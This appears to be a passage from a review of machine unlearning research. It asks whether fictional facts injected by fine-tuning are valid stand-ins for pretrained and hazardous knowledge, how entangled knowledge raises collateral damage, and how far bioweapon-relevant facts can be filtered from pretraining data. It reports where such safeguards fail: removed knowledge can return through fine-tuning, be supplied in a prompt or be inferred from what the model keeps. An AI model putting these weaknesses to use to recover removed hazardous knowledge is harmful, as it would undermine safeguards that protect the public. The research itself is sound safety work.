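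The part about pretrained knowledge has a different weakness, because its proof does not depend on pretraining. If an experimenter started from the model that has learned all of TOFU's fictional authors, counted the retained authors as the facts to keep, and made the same assumptions, the same bound would follow for injected knowledge.

The bound depends mostly on the penalty assumption. This assumption applies to every small change in the weights, so it rules out in advance any change that removes the target and leaves the other facts alone. If the target depended on one weight and the retained facts on another, changing the first weight would remove the target without affecting the retained facts, and the assumption would be false. Researchers disagree about whether large networks allow such changes. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and call the bound a conditional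 result.

The bound also covers only models whose weights are close to the original's. A model retrained without the target might keep all its other knowledge but have weights too different for the bound to apply. The mathematics makes the objection to stand-ins precise, but the evidence has to come from experiments that measure how much other knowledge is lost when the target is removed.

### Damage to other knowledge

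The largest reported difference in damage to a model's other abilities comes from Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*. They taught LLaVA-v1.5-13B about 100 invented people, then removed its knowledge of 50 of them. Separately, they chose 45 celebrities whom the model already knew well and removed its knowledge of 20. They used gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL term, and NPO, and measured the damage with MMBench, a test of general visual skills such as recognising objects and understanding charts. The model lost at most about 10% of its MMBench score when they removed invented people, but more than 90% when they removed celebrities.

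Kawakami and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model how a celebrity is related to other people and things, which makes it hard to remove only that celebrity. That could explain why a model forgets other celebrities, but it hardly explains why the model can no longer read a chart. A loss of 90% looks more like the general collapse that gradient ascent often causes.

The two experiments differ in more than the origin of the facts. The paper states that the team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, for the invented people, but does not say so for the celebrities. The choice of which weights to update can greatly affect the results. In another test, gradient ascent reduced the MMBench score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it updated the language model and the component that connects it to the image encoder, but to 48.8 when it updated the language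 model alone.

Removing injected knowledge sometimes damaged the model too. When Kawakami and colleagues removed knowledge of 50 invented people in five successive batches of ten, the model lost almost all its general ability. The number of updates can evidently affect the amount of damage as much as the origin of the facts does.

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) offers a more useful comparison because gradient ascent removed the target completely in every case. The team removed knowledge of 30 real people learned in pretraining and 20 injected TOFU authors, one person at a time. Below, "facts about others" is the percentage of previously known facts about other people that the model still got right. The general score is an average over seven benchmarks.

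| Model | Origin of target | Facts about others | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Pretraining | 12.4 | 62.2 → 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Injected | 67.9 | 62.6 → 60.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Pretraining | 20.6 | 57.6 → 43.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Injected | 4.1 | 60.4 → 51.4 |

In both models, removing pretrained people harmed general ability more than removing injected ones, as the objection predicts. The effect on facts about other people depended on the model. In Llama3.1-8B, removing one injected author also removed nearly all knowledge of the others, much as Ma and colleagues found with some methods.

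The amount of text is a possible confounder. The forget text for a real person came from Wikipedia, while the text for an invented author was 20 answers from TOFU. Longer texts may have required more updates and so caused more general damage.

The difference also shrank with a better method. Yamashita and colleagues had the model write what it knew about the target, as short factual statements and as longer descriptions, and then applied gradient ascent to that text. The general score fell by only 3.1 points in Mistral-7B and 2.5 in Llama3.1-8B for pretrained people, compared with 1.1 and 0.3 for injected ones. The models retained more facts about other people when the target came from pretraining (84% against 69% in Mistral-7B, and 70% against 61% in Llama3.1-8B). Much of the extra damage from removing pretrained people therefore came from a crude method.

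### Editing methods reverse the pattern

Researchers in the neighbouring field of knowledge editing change particular facts in a model, usually to correct or update them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, used editing methods for unlearning by replacing the correct answer with a refusal. The pretrained knowledge they removed was 40 world facts from TOFU's test data, and the injected knowledge was the answers to 20 questions about PISTOL's invented contracts. Their methods included AlphaEdit, which restricts its changes to directions that should not affect other knowledge, and WISE, which stores its changes in a separate memory.

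The table shows how much Llama2-7B's answers overlap with the correct ones. A good method scores low on facts to forget and high on facts to keep. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.82 on the world facts and 1.0 on the contracts.

| Method | World facts: forget | World facts: keep | Contracts: forget | Contracts: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
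| Preference optimisation | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| WISE (editing) | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The three basic unlearning methods did better on the injected contracts, and the two editing methods did better on the pretrained facts. AlphaEdit removed the world facts while keeping most of the others, but when it removed contract facts, it also cut the model's score on the rest by three-quarters. The paper suggests that pretraining and fine-tuning may store knowledge differently, and that editing methods suit pretrained facts because their designers built them to edit such facts.

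AlphaEdit may instead have failed because the contract facts were hard to tell apart. PISTOL's contracts share companies and a common form, whereas the world facts are a miscellaneous collection. Under either explanation, injected facts are not always easier to remove, since they were harder to remove than world facts with AlphaEdit.

### Invented facts learned from the start

In nearly all these comparisons, the injected facts are invented and the pretrained facts are real, so a difference in how easily they are removed could come from whether the facts are real or from when the model learned them. One way to separate these explanations is to train a model on invented facts from the beginning.

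Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, did this with a small network of 31 million parameters. They trained it only on artificial facts, each linking a subject to an object through a relationship, as a sentence might link a person to an employer. Each of the 120,000 subjects had six relationships, and the researchers drew every object at random from 400 possibilities. The vocabulary was also artificial, so two unrelated facts could not share a word by accident. The trained model got about 95% of the facts right.

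Changing one fact, or ten, did little harm to the rest, but forgetting a whole relationship did much more harm. When Iofinova and Alistarh fine-tuned the model to give the same object for every subject in a relationship, its accuracy on the remaining facts fell to between 70 and 80%. They found this surprising, because the model could have kept its stored facts and learned to give one fixed answer. Removing a large group of facts damaged the others even though the facts were invented and statistically independent of one another.

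This shows that facts are not easy to remove just because they are invented. But the model was small and the researchers had deliberately filled it almost to capacity, which may have forced facts to share more of the network than they would in a large model. The researchers also removed a sixth of everything the model knew. *Behemoth* has no comparison group of facts injected later, so it cannot show how much difference timing makes.

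Two further experiments tested facts that depend on each other. In one, the values of two relationships always matched, so either could be inferred from the other. After full fine-tuning to remove the first relationship, the model still recalled the second almost perfectly. In the other experiment, one fact about a subject implied another, as an employer might imply a town. Changing the first fact almost never changed the second. Facts with a strong logical connection can therefore be stored separately, while *Behemoth*'s independent facts were damaged together. This means that logical implications between facts poorly predict what an unlearning method will damage.

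*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) also used invented facts from the start of training, in GPT-2 models trained from scratch on fake biographies. Biographies that appeared more often were harder to unlearn. The paper found a similar trend for questions about real facts in OLMo-7B, whose available pretraining data makes it possible to count how often each fact appeared.

### How the facts were taught

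The difficulty of removal can also vary when every fact is invented and injected. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) kept the facts the same and changed only the text used to teach them. One of their datasets contains 862 facts about 100 invented people, and the model had to forget 100 of those facts.

They measured how selectively the model forgot by plotting its score on facts to keep against its score on facts to forget as unlearning proceeded, with both scores relative to their starting values. The area under this curve is 0.5 if both scores fall at the same rate and approaches 1 if the model loses only the facts it was meant to forget.

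In some runs the model learned each fact from a single sentence, and in others from several paraphrases. Removal worked as well or better after training on paraphrases in 44 of 48 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. The model also learned the facts better from paraphrases. When tested on unfamiliar wordings, Llama2-7B gave the right completion an average probability of 0.68 after training on paraphrases, compared with 0.47 after training on single sentences. A fact that a model knows better is therefore not always harder to remove.

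Passages that combined several facts had the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues trained the model on short biographies that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. With gradient ascent on paraphrased forget texts, the area for Llama2-7B was 0.49, compared with 0.64 when it had learned each fact from separate paraphrased sentences. At 0.49, the method was removing both kinds of fact at about the same rate. When the biographies were written as a series of separate sentences, one per fact, the area rose to 0.60. Selectivity also improved when the model had to forget everything about certain people, so that no biography contained both kinds of fact.

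These experiments used only fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues leave pretraining to future work. In pretraining data, an encyclopaedia or textbook usually puts many facts in one passage, which should make selective removal harder. But a well-known fact also appears in many different wordings, which on this evidence should make removal easier.

### Fiction or late injection

Late injection explains the gap better than fictional content does. A network has no separate way of storing fictional facts, so it represents an invented author as it would any rare name with some facts attached. *Behemoth* shows that invented facts can be hard to remove if the model learned them in its original training, and the fake biographies, like real facts, became harder to unlearn the more they were repeated. This evidence is indirect because neither study injected the same facts late for comparison.

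"Late injection" also combines several differences that the published comparisons do not separate:

- Repetition: a TOFU model sees each answer five times, whereas a celebrity may appear in thousands of documents.
- Recency: an injected fact is among the last things the model learned, and no later training has built on it.
- Number of contexts: TOFU teaches each fact in one question and answer, while pretraining presents a celebrity in news, interviews and encyclopaedias, together with many other people and events.

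There is direct evidence that repetition makes removal harder. The evidence on contexts is mixed, since varied wording helped but mixed passages hurt. None of these studies isolates the effect of recency. An experiment could do so by injecting facts, training the model further on unrelated text, and then trying to remove the facts.

Separating all these causes requires teaching the same facts during pretraining and, in another model, afterward. *Hubble* (2025) shows how to do the first, since its developers inserted chosen material into the pretraining corpus of some models and also trained standard ones. An experimenter could insert invented biographies in the same way, then fine-tune a standard model on the same biographies, with identical wording and the same number of repetitions. If the biographies learned in pretraining were still harder to remove at the same level of forgetting, timing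 itself would matter. If both sets were equally hard to remove, researchers could keep using injected facts, provided they taught those facts as often and in as many contexts as the knowledge the facts stand in for.

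## Whether shared structure makes removal more costly

Critics of stand-ins also assume that removing hazardous knowledge harms useful knowledge more when a model stores the two together. Zephyr-7B lost virology knowledge after RMU, which is consistent with this assumption, but a poor retain set could also explain the loss. The lower bound that Chew and colleagues derived doesn't settle the question, because they assume that every small change to the weights harms retained knowledge.

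### An illustration with two directions

An example far simpler than a real network illustrates how overlap could make removal harder. Suppose a model's scores on the forget set and the retain set both change linearly with its weights. Each score then rises fastest in one direction. Let $a$ and $b$ be unit vectors in those directions for the forget and retain scores, respectively. Their overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, $r=a\cdot b$.

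A plain forgetting step moves the weights a distance $g$ straight against $a$, which lowers the forget score by $g$. It also lowers the retain score by

$$g\,(a\cdot b)=rg$$

If $g$ is 1, the model loses 0.1 points of retained knowledge at $r=0.1$ and 0.9 points at $r=0.9$.

A more careful step spares the retain score by moving only along the part of $a$ at right angles to $b$. That part, $a-rb$, has length $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so the forget score falls more slowly along it. To lower the forget score by the same amount, the weights must move a distance of

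$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

The step is $1.005g$ long at $r=0.1$ and $2.29g$ long at $r=0.9$. The extra distance does no harm in the linear example. In a real network, the scores follow curves, and the error from treating them as straight lines grows roughly with the square of the distance. A step 2.29 times as long therefore causes about 5.3 times as much unplanned change.

High overlap with one retained direction thus makes clean removal harder but not impossible. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (2025). To a first approximation, a small step leaves the retain loss unchanged exactly when it is at right angles to the gradients of all the retained examples. Such a step can still reduce the unwanted knowledge unless the forget gradient lies within the span of the retained gradients.

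That exception matters more as the amount of retained knowledge grows. According to *Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025), a network with $d$ weights has $d-N$ free dimensions left after the developer fixes its loss on $N$ retained examples, provided the examples' gradients are independent. A model with 7 billion weights may have learned from trillions of tokens, each a prediction that someone might want to preserve. But many of those predictions depend on the same weights in the same way, so we can't work out how many free dimensions are left by counting predictions.

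Small overlaps can also add up. Suppose the forget direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with each of $k$ retained directions, all at right angles to one another. The free part of the forget direction then has length $\sqrt{1-0.01k}$. With 50 retained directions, a careful step has to be 1.4 times as long as a plain one, and with 99, ten times as long. With 100, there is no free step. A hazardous topic could therefore be hard to remove even if it is only slightly linked to each of many ordinary subjects.

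In practice, nobody can compute the gradients of everything a model should keep. Shamsian and colleagues protect each example in a small batch separately, because a step that preserves only the batch's average loss can lower the loss on one example while raising it on another. Knowledge that the batch does not represent remains unprotected.

### How SGTM separates a subject during training

Evidence from real language models has mostly been indirect. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that retained examples lost more accuracy if the model represented them similarly to the forget set. Such examples probably also resemble the forget set in subject and wording, so the shared representation may not be the cause. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reduced the overlap between forget and retain sets in TOFU and MUSE by pushing the forget-set representations away during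 unlearning, but this changes the algorithm as well as the overlap.

A cleaner test needs several models that learned the same material but differ in how separately they store it from other knowledge. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) can produce such models. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Beyond Data Filtering* to confine knowledge of a subject to a small part of a network, so that a developer can delete that part after training.

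They reserved a few components in every layer for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process each word. They then trained the model on Wikipedia, treating three groups of articles differently:

- For articles labelled as biology, only the reserved weights learn. The training procedure sets the updates to all other weights to zero.
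- For a random tenth of the other articles, the procedure switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- For the remaining articles, training proceeds as usual.

The third group matters because labels are never perfect. For example, an article on medicine may contain a lot of biology. Once the reserved weights start to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly updates them too. In a separate test, Shilov and colleagues tried to confine Spanish to the reserved part of a bilingual model and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted that part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on about 965,000 Spanish tokens.

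Deleting the biology weights from the Wikipedia model removed more biology, at any given level of other knowledge, than leaving biology articles out of the training data. The removal was also hard to reverse, taking 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 for a model unlearned with RMU. But training took about 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a related method with removable modules for subjects such as virology and nuclear physics, and tested it on models with up to 5 billion parameters.

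### Six models with the same training data

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt used SGTM to produce models that differ in how separately they store biology. They then applied ordinary unlearning methods, which used no information about how the models were trained, instead of deleting the biology weights.

They trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. One model had only standard training. The others used SGTM for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training steps. The forget set was all articles classified as biology, about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and the earth and environment formed an "adjacent" group, and all other subjects formed the retain set.

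To check that the models really differed, the researchers ran 1,024 test passages from each group through them and recorded the final layer's activations, averaged over each passage. They compared the resulting clouds of points with three measures:

- The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between them.
- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the clouds' average positions after a transformation that also makes differences in shape visible.
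- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over 512 random directions.

All three showed biology moving away from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps grew. The largest change came between 40 and 60%, so the models formed two clusters of three. Biology separated from the adjacent subjects about two-thirds as much as from the unrelated ones. The adjacent and unrelated subjects, which served as a control, also moved apart, but a quarter to a third as much as biology and the unrelated subjects did.

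The team then removed biology with RMU, weighted gradient ascent (WGA) and weight divergence regularisation (WDR). WGA adds a retain term to gradient ascent and gives extra weight to the tokens the model predicts most confidently. WDR trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their starting values, and never uses the biology text. For each method, the researchers tried four to six settings with five random seeds, and stopped a run soon after the model became worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles.

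The table compares the models that stored biology most separately with the one that had only standard training. It shows the damage to each model when its loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the model typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before.

| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
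| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, but error ranges overlap | Slightly lower, but error ranges overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The WGA result is the strongest. The standard model had the most damage at every level of forgetting, and the six models fell into the same two clusters as in the measurements of separation. The RMU result is less secure, partly because RMU did little damage to any of the models. The losses it caused on unrelated subjects were about a hundredth the size of WDR's, so the fourfold difference is between two small numbers. One model with only 20% SGTM training also did as well as the well-separated ones.

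The adjacent subjects matter most for hazardous knowledge because they correspond to the virology or computer security that a developer would want to keep. None of the three methods included training on adjacent articles, so nothing protected this knowledge directly. For these subjects, almost all the evidence for an effect of entanglement comes from WGA. Wybitul and colleagues think RMU's effects on adjacent subjects may have been too small to reveal an order.

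This is the best available evidence that shared structure makes unlearning do more damage to retained knowledge, because neither the data nor the algorithm can explain the differences. But SGTM changes the whole training procedure, as the researchers acknowledge. It both concentrates biology in a few chosen components and separates biology's activations from those of other subjects. An unlearning method might do less damage because the knowledge is in one place, regardless of how much it shares with other subjects. The researchers treat location and entanglement as distinct possible causes, but their experiment varies both.

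The experiment is also small. Zephyr-7B, the smallest model in the main WMDP experiments, has nearly 30 times as many parameters as the models here. The five random seeds apply to the unlearning runs. Each level of SGTM has only one trained model, so the main contrast is between three models and three others. The forget set was biology as a whole, from botany to zoology. A developer concerned about weapons would want to remove a much narrower area and keep most of the rest. The experiment does not show how large the effect would be for a forget set that narrow.

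### Links among the facts to be forgotten

Entanglement can also affect whether unlearning removes the unwanted knowledge at all. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, which introduces a framework called SKEB, Shah, Hu and Le studied how closely the facts in a forget set are linked to one another, rather than to knowledge the model should keep.

Their two subjects were the Harry Potter books and US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject, they built a network of people, places and events that appear together in the source texts. The Harry Potter network has 1,296 entities and 35,922 links, and the senators' network has 1,550 entities and 53,835 links. The researchers wrote or collected 300 questions about each subject and added three persuasive versions of every question, such as one that claims to come from an official. Each version received a score:

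$$S(x)=\sum_{n\in N_x}\text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

Here $N_x$ is the set of entities in question $x$, $\text{freq}(n)$ is the number of times entity $n$ appears in the question, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between $n$ and the nearest central figure. A question in which Harry Potter and a minor character two links away appear once each would score $1+0.85^2=1.72$.

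The team tested OPT-2.7B, LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and LLaMA-2-13B. They applied two unlearning methods to each subject. Eldan and Russinovich's method trains the model to give generic continuations, and the other method uses gradient ascent plus a KL term. The team graded each answer as correct or incorrect using a panel of language models calibrated against human judgements.

The researchers also took 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring questions from each subject and rewrote them to raise or lower the score without changing their meaning. To raise it, they might replace a pronoun with a character's name. The last two columns give the share of correct answers before and after rewriting.

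| | Correlation between score and correct answers | Low-scoring questions, score raised | High-scoring questions, score lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 | – | – |
| Generic continuations | +0.16 to +0.33 | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.74 → 0.12 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | −0.14 to −0.25 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

Well-connected facts were still the most likely to survive training on generic continuations, but after gradient ascent they were the least likely to survive in all eight combinations of subject and model. The researchers suggest that training on generic continuations changes the model's output and leaves the underlying links in place. Gradient ascent changes the weights that store the facts, and a well-connected fact shares its weights with many others in the forget set, so removing any of those others also damages the shared weights.

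The rewriting experiment supports this account, but some of the figures don't fit it. Before rewriting, the model unlearned by gradient ascent answered 37% of the high-scoring questions correctly and 13% of the low-scoring ones, the opposite of what a negative correlation would produce. Questions with an appeal to authority had the highest average scores, yet under gradient ascent they produced 5 to 17 percentage points more correct answers than the plain versions. The score also depends as much on a question's wording as on the fact it asks about. Adding a name gives the model another clue, which could raise recall even if the fact has few links.

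The paper proposes using the scores to predict which questions an unlearned model will still answer. Its best predictor had an AUC of 0.834 (0.5 is chance) on questions left out of its training. It did less well when the researchers trained it on one subject and tested it on the other.

SKEB does not measure damage to knowledge the model should keep, so it cannot show that entanglement makes removal more damaging. It does show why "harder to remove" is too vague a description of entangled knowledge. If the researchers are right about gradient ascent, links among facts help it remove a whole subject. Shared weights would presumably also spread the damage to knowledge outside the forget set, so the same entanglement could make a method both very thorough and very damaging.

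### Better optimisation can lower the cost

The careful step in the two-direction example suggests that a good method could avoid much of the damage a crude one causes. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage method designed for cases where part of the retain set closely resembles the forget set.

The first stage raises the loss on the forget set. A penalty keeps the loss on unrelated retained examples at its original value, and grows automatically if that loss drifts. This stage leaves out retained examples closely related to the forget set, because training on them would work against the forgetting, so the model gets worse at them. The second stage repairs this damage by training the model on those related examples, but removes the part of each update that would change the average loss on the forget set or on the unrelated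 examples.

An average can hide a failure, however. Suppose two forgotten images both have a loss of 5. If the repair lowers one to 0.1 and raises the other to 9.9, the average is still 5, but the model has relearned the first image. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on the Wasserstein-2 distance, which compares the sorted losses before and after:

$$W_2=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

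In this example the distance is 4.9, so the penalty detects a change that the average misses.

They tested the method on a network that sorts pictures into 20 broad groups, including fish. The network had to stop classifying aquarium fish correctly but still recognise four other kinds of fish. The table gives accuracy on new pictures, with two of the nine rival methods for comparison.

| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
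|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| Two-stage method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

DELETE almost completely destroyed the network's ability to recognise other fish. Average accuracy over all 99 retained categories would barely show this, falling only from about 85% to 79%. The two-stage method removed nearly as much knowledge of aquarium fish and kept almost all the accuracy on other fish. Without the Wasserstein penalty, accuracy on aquarium fish rose to 14.3%.

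Much of the damage in this test therefore came from the rival methods rather than from an unavoidable conflict. But when the two-stage method reduced accuracy on the forget set from 81% to 25% in a task with celebrity photographs, it also lowered accuracy on closely related photographs from 90% to 75%.

These were classifiers, which makes the task easier than removing knowledge from a model that writes text. Random guessing among 20 groups would be right 5% of the time, so an accuracy of 2.3% suggests that the network still recognises aquarium fish and has learned to put them in a different group. A network that had never seen aquarium fish might well classify many of them as fish. The method also needs examples of the related knowledge, so a developer has to know in advance what the unlearning will damage.

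Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025) apply similar ideas to language models in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*. Their method puts more effort into forgetting examples that lie closer to retained knowledge, and limits how far the model moves past the answers expected from a model retrained without the forgotten examples. Adding this method to NPO combined with gradient difference raised forget quality from 0.09 to 0.79 on TOFU's 5% task, without reducing utility. They tested it only on TOFU and MUSE.

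Zhou and colleagues also tested their projection on WMDP. Adding it to SimNPO improved the overlap with correct answers on MUSE's retain set by 17%. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the projection lowered accuracy by only 0.36%, without harming the MMLU score. The two figures measure different things, so they do not prove that the hazardous material was harder to separate, but they give little reason to expect the large gains on stand-ins to extend to hazardous knowledge.

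### When complete removal may be impossible

Better optimisation cannot make a model forget something that its retained knowledge implies. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, point out that tests of unlearning usually assume the forget and retain sets are independent. If they are not, successful unlearning may be impossible. Removing the forget set can weaken knowledge of the retain set, and training on the retain set can bring back what the model had forgotten.

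Feng and colleagues found signs of such dependence even in TOFU. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on questions about other authors also rose significantly, although knowing facts about one invented person should not help with questions about another. They attribute this to spurious correlations in the data. For example, the model may have learned what a correct answer tends to look like when GPT-4 writes the questions.

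If a model can infer the removed knowledge from what it keeps, whether unlearning is possible depends on the goal. If the goal is to match a reference model retrained on only the retained data, these inferences are no obstacle in principle, because the reference model can make them too. For hazardous knowledge, the goal is usually that the model cannot give the answer at all. If the answer follows from ordinary science that the model keeps, a developer must either remove some of that science or accept that the model may work out the answer.

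Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, turn a similar argument into a theorem about image generators. Let $\kappa$ be the share of a concept's region of activations that other concepts also occupy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the generator still draws the concept after unlearning. The average change in activations for other concepts, $\gamma$, must then satisfy

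$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the generated image can change as the activations change. If $\kappa$ is above zero, perfect erasure without any effect on other concepts is impossible. The estimated overlap is 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs, so if $L$ is the same, the minimum disturbance is 3.3 times as large for dogs.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that erasing a concept must shift the activations for every prompt in that concept's region. If a prompt for a donkey falls within the region for horses, this assumption already implies that removing horses disturbs the donkey prompt's activations. A change in activations does not necessarily make the picture worse, so experiments are needed to show how much the bound matters in practice.

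Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods, and none combined strong erasure with good preservation of related concepts. STEREO, one of the most thorough at erasing, scored 32 for preserving concepts related to castles, such as palaces and fortresses, but only 1.8 for concepts related to dogs. Its average across five concepts was 18. SEOT, a gentler method, averaged 85, but indirect prompts brought back the erased concept 24.5% of the time, compared with 3.5% for STEREO. Even for castles, which overlap little with other concepts, STEREO preserved far less than SEOT did on average, so the strength of the erasure mattered at least as much as the overlap.

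## How far hazardous knowledge can be separated from general expertise

The objection to stand-ins also assumes that weapons-relevant knowledge is closely tied to general expertise, which is truer of some kinds of knowledge than of others. Recent experiments suggest that a model can lack many specific hazardous facts and still do well at most other things. The practical skill and reasoning that an attacker needs seem much harder to remove, because a vaccine researcher needs them too.

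### Dangerous abilities from harmless knowledge

Barez and colleagues argue that a model may be able to work out what it has forgotten by combining harmless knowledge it kept. They add that removing knowledge of one way to make a chemical could even lead the model to suggest another that starts from different materials. If so, the danger does not come from any one document, and no forget set can fully represent it.

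Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, but that removing the whole course from a model would go much too far. They also show how a concept can survive when a developer removes its obvious sources. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were people's own photographs from places such as Disney World.

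Users can also put the removed information in a prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if it had never been unlearned. Bogen and colleagues add that the risk depends on what the user already knows. Someone who has found instructions elsewhere may only need a model to explain a difficult step or supply one missing detail, which may be harmless in itself.

These arguments show that unlearning cannot guarantee safety, but not how often a model can reconstruct the removed knowledge. That probably depends on how well the model reasons and how much related knowledge it has kept. Unlearning could still be worthwhile if it forced attackers to find the important facts themselves.

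### Facts, know-how and reasoning

A specific fact, such as the result of one experiment, is the easiest kind of knowledge to target. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that scientific and engineering facts are precise and come from only a small part of the training documents. A developer can therefore hope to find most of those documents, or to write a forget set that covers the same facts. The main exceptions are facts that the model can infer from other facts.

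Practical know-how includes keeping cells alive, noticing that a sample is contaminated and finding out why an experiment failed. Manuals cover some of it, and people learn the rest at the bench. A developer could try to remove descriptions of the few procedures with mainly harmful uses. But most know-how is useful for any project in the same laboratory, so removing it would make the model worse for everyone in the field.

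General reasoning includes ordering steps, comparing explanations and combining results from several papers. It is not specific to any one subject, and removing it would ruin the model. The same reasoning would let a model fill in missing facts.

WMDP mostly tests facts, so a low score is much better evidence about missing facts than about missing know-how or reasoning.

### Models that never read the dangerous text

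The strongest evidence that hazardous facts are separable comes from models that never learned them. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had filtered out text related to biological threats.

The filter had up to two stages. For the first, a language model processed 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget corpus and listed technical terms that rarely appear in general writing. Further selection reduced the list to 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document containing at least two of them. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and approved those it classified as harmless. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

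The strong filter used only the word list and discarded every document the list flagged. The weaker filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but used the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific papers and instructions. The researchers replaced the documents they removed, so all the models trained on the same amount of text.

They also had to revise the test because three other language models could all answer the same 405 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions from the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%. One revised version left out those 405 questions. Another measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the list of options. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

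| | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, first 500 billion tokens | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, last 50 billion tokens | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| WMDP biology, without the guessable questions | 42.97 | 35.37 | 33.99 |
| WMDP biology, answers scored separately | 36.34 | 24.44 | 26.77 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 44.92 | 43.21 | 44.82 |

Filtering brought the models' scores down to about the level of guessing when they could not compare the answer options, but they kept at least half of their above-chance accuracy when they could. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models use general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Another possibility is that knowledge of ordinary biology helps a model rule out wrong answers, which would be a mild form of the inference that Barez and colleagues describe.

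Further tests suggest that the filtered models lacked the facts. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models equally, by about two percentage points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the filtered models' lower scores. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. If the knowledge had only been suppressed, fine-tuning should have restored it much sooner.

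This is a problem for the strongest version of the entanglement claim. The models were trained on a great deal of other science but still could not infer most of the missing answers. However, they were weak models. The unfiltered one scored 52.8% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. A model that reasons better might infer more from the same training data.

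### Answers supplied in the prompt

The filtered models could still use hazardous information if someone gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of papers in WMDP's forget corpus. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the summary but trivial with it. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one.

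The filter had removed facts without removing the ability to read and apply them, as expected if factual knowledge is distinct from reasoning. The test was easy, however, because each answer was in the summary. It shows that the models could understand a technical passage, which takes much less skill than planning an experiment or solving a laboratory problem.

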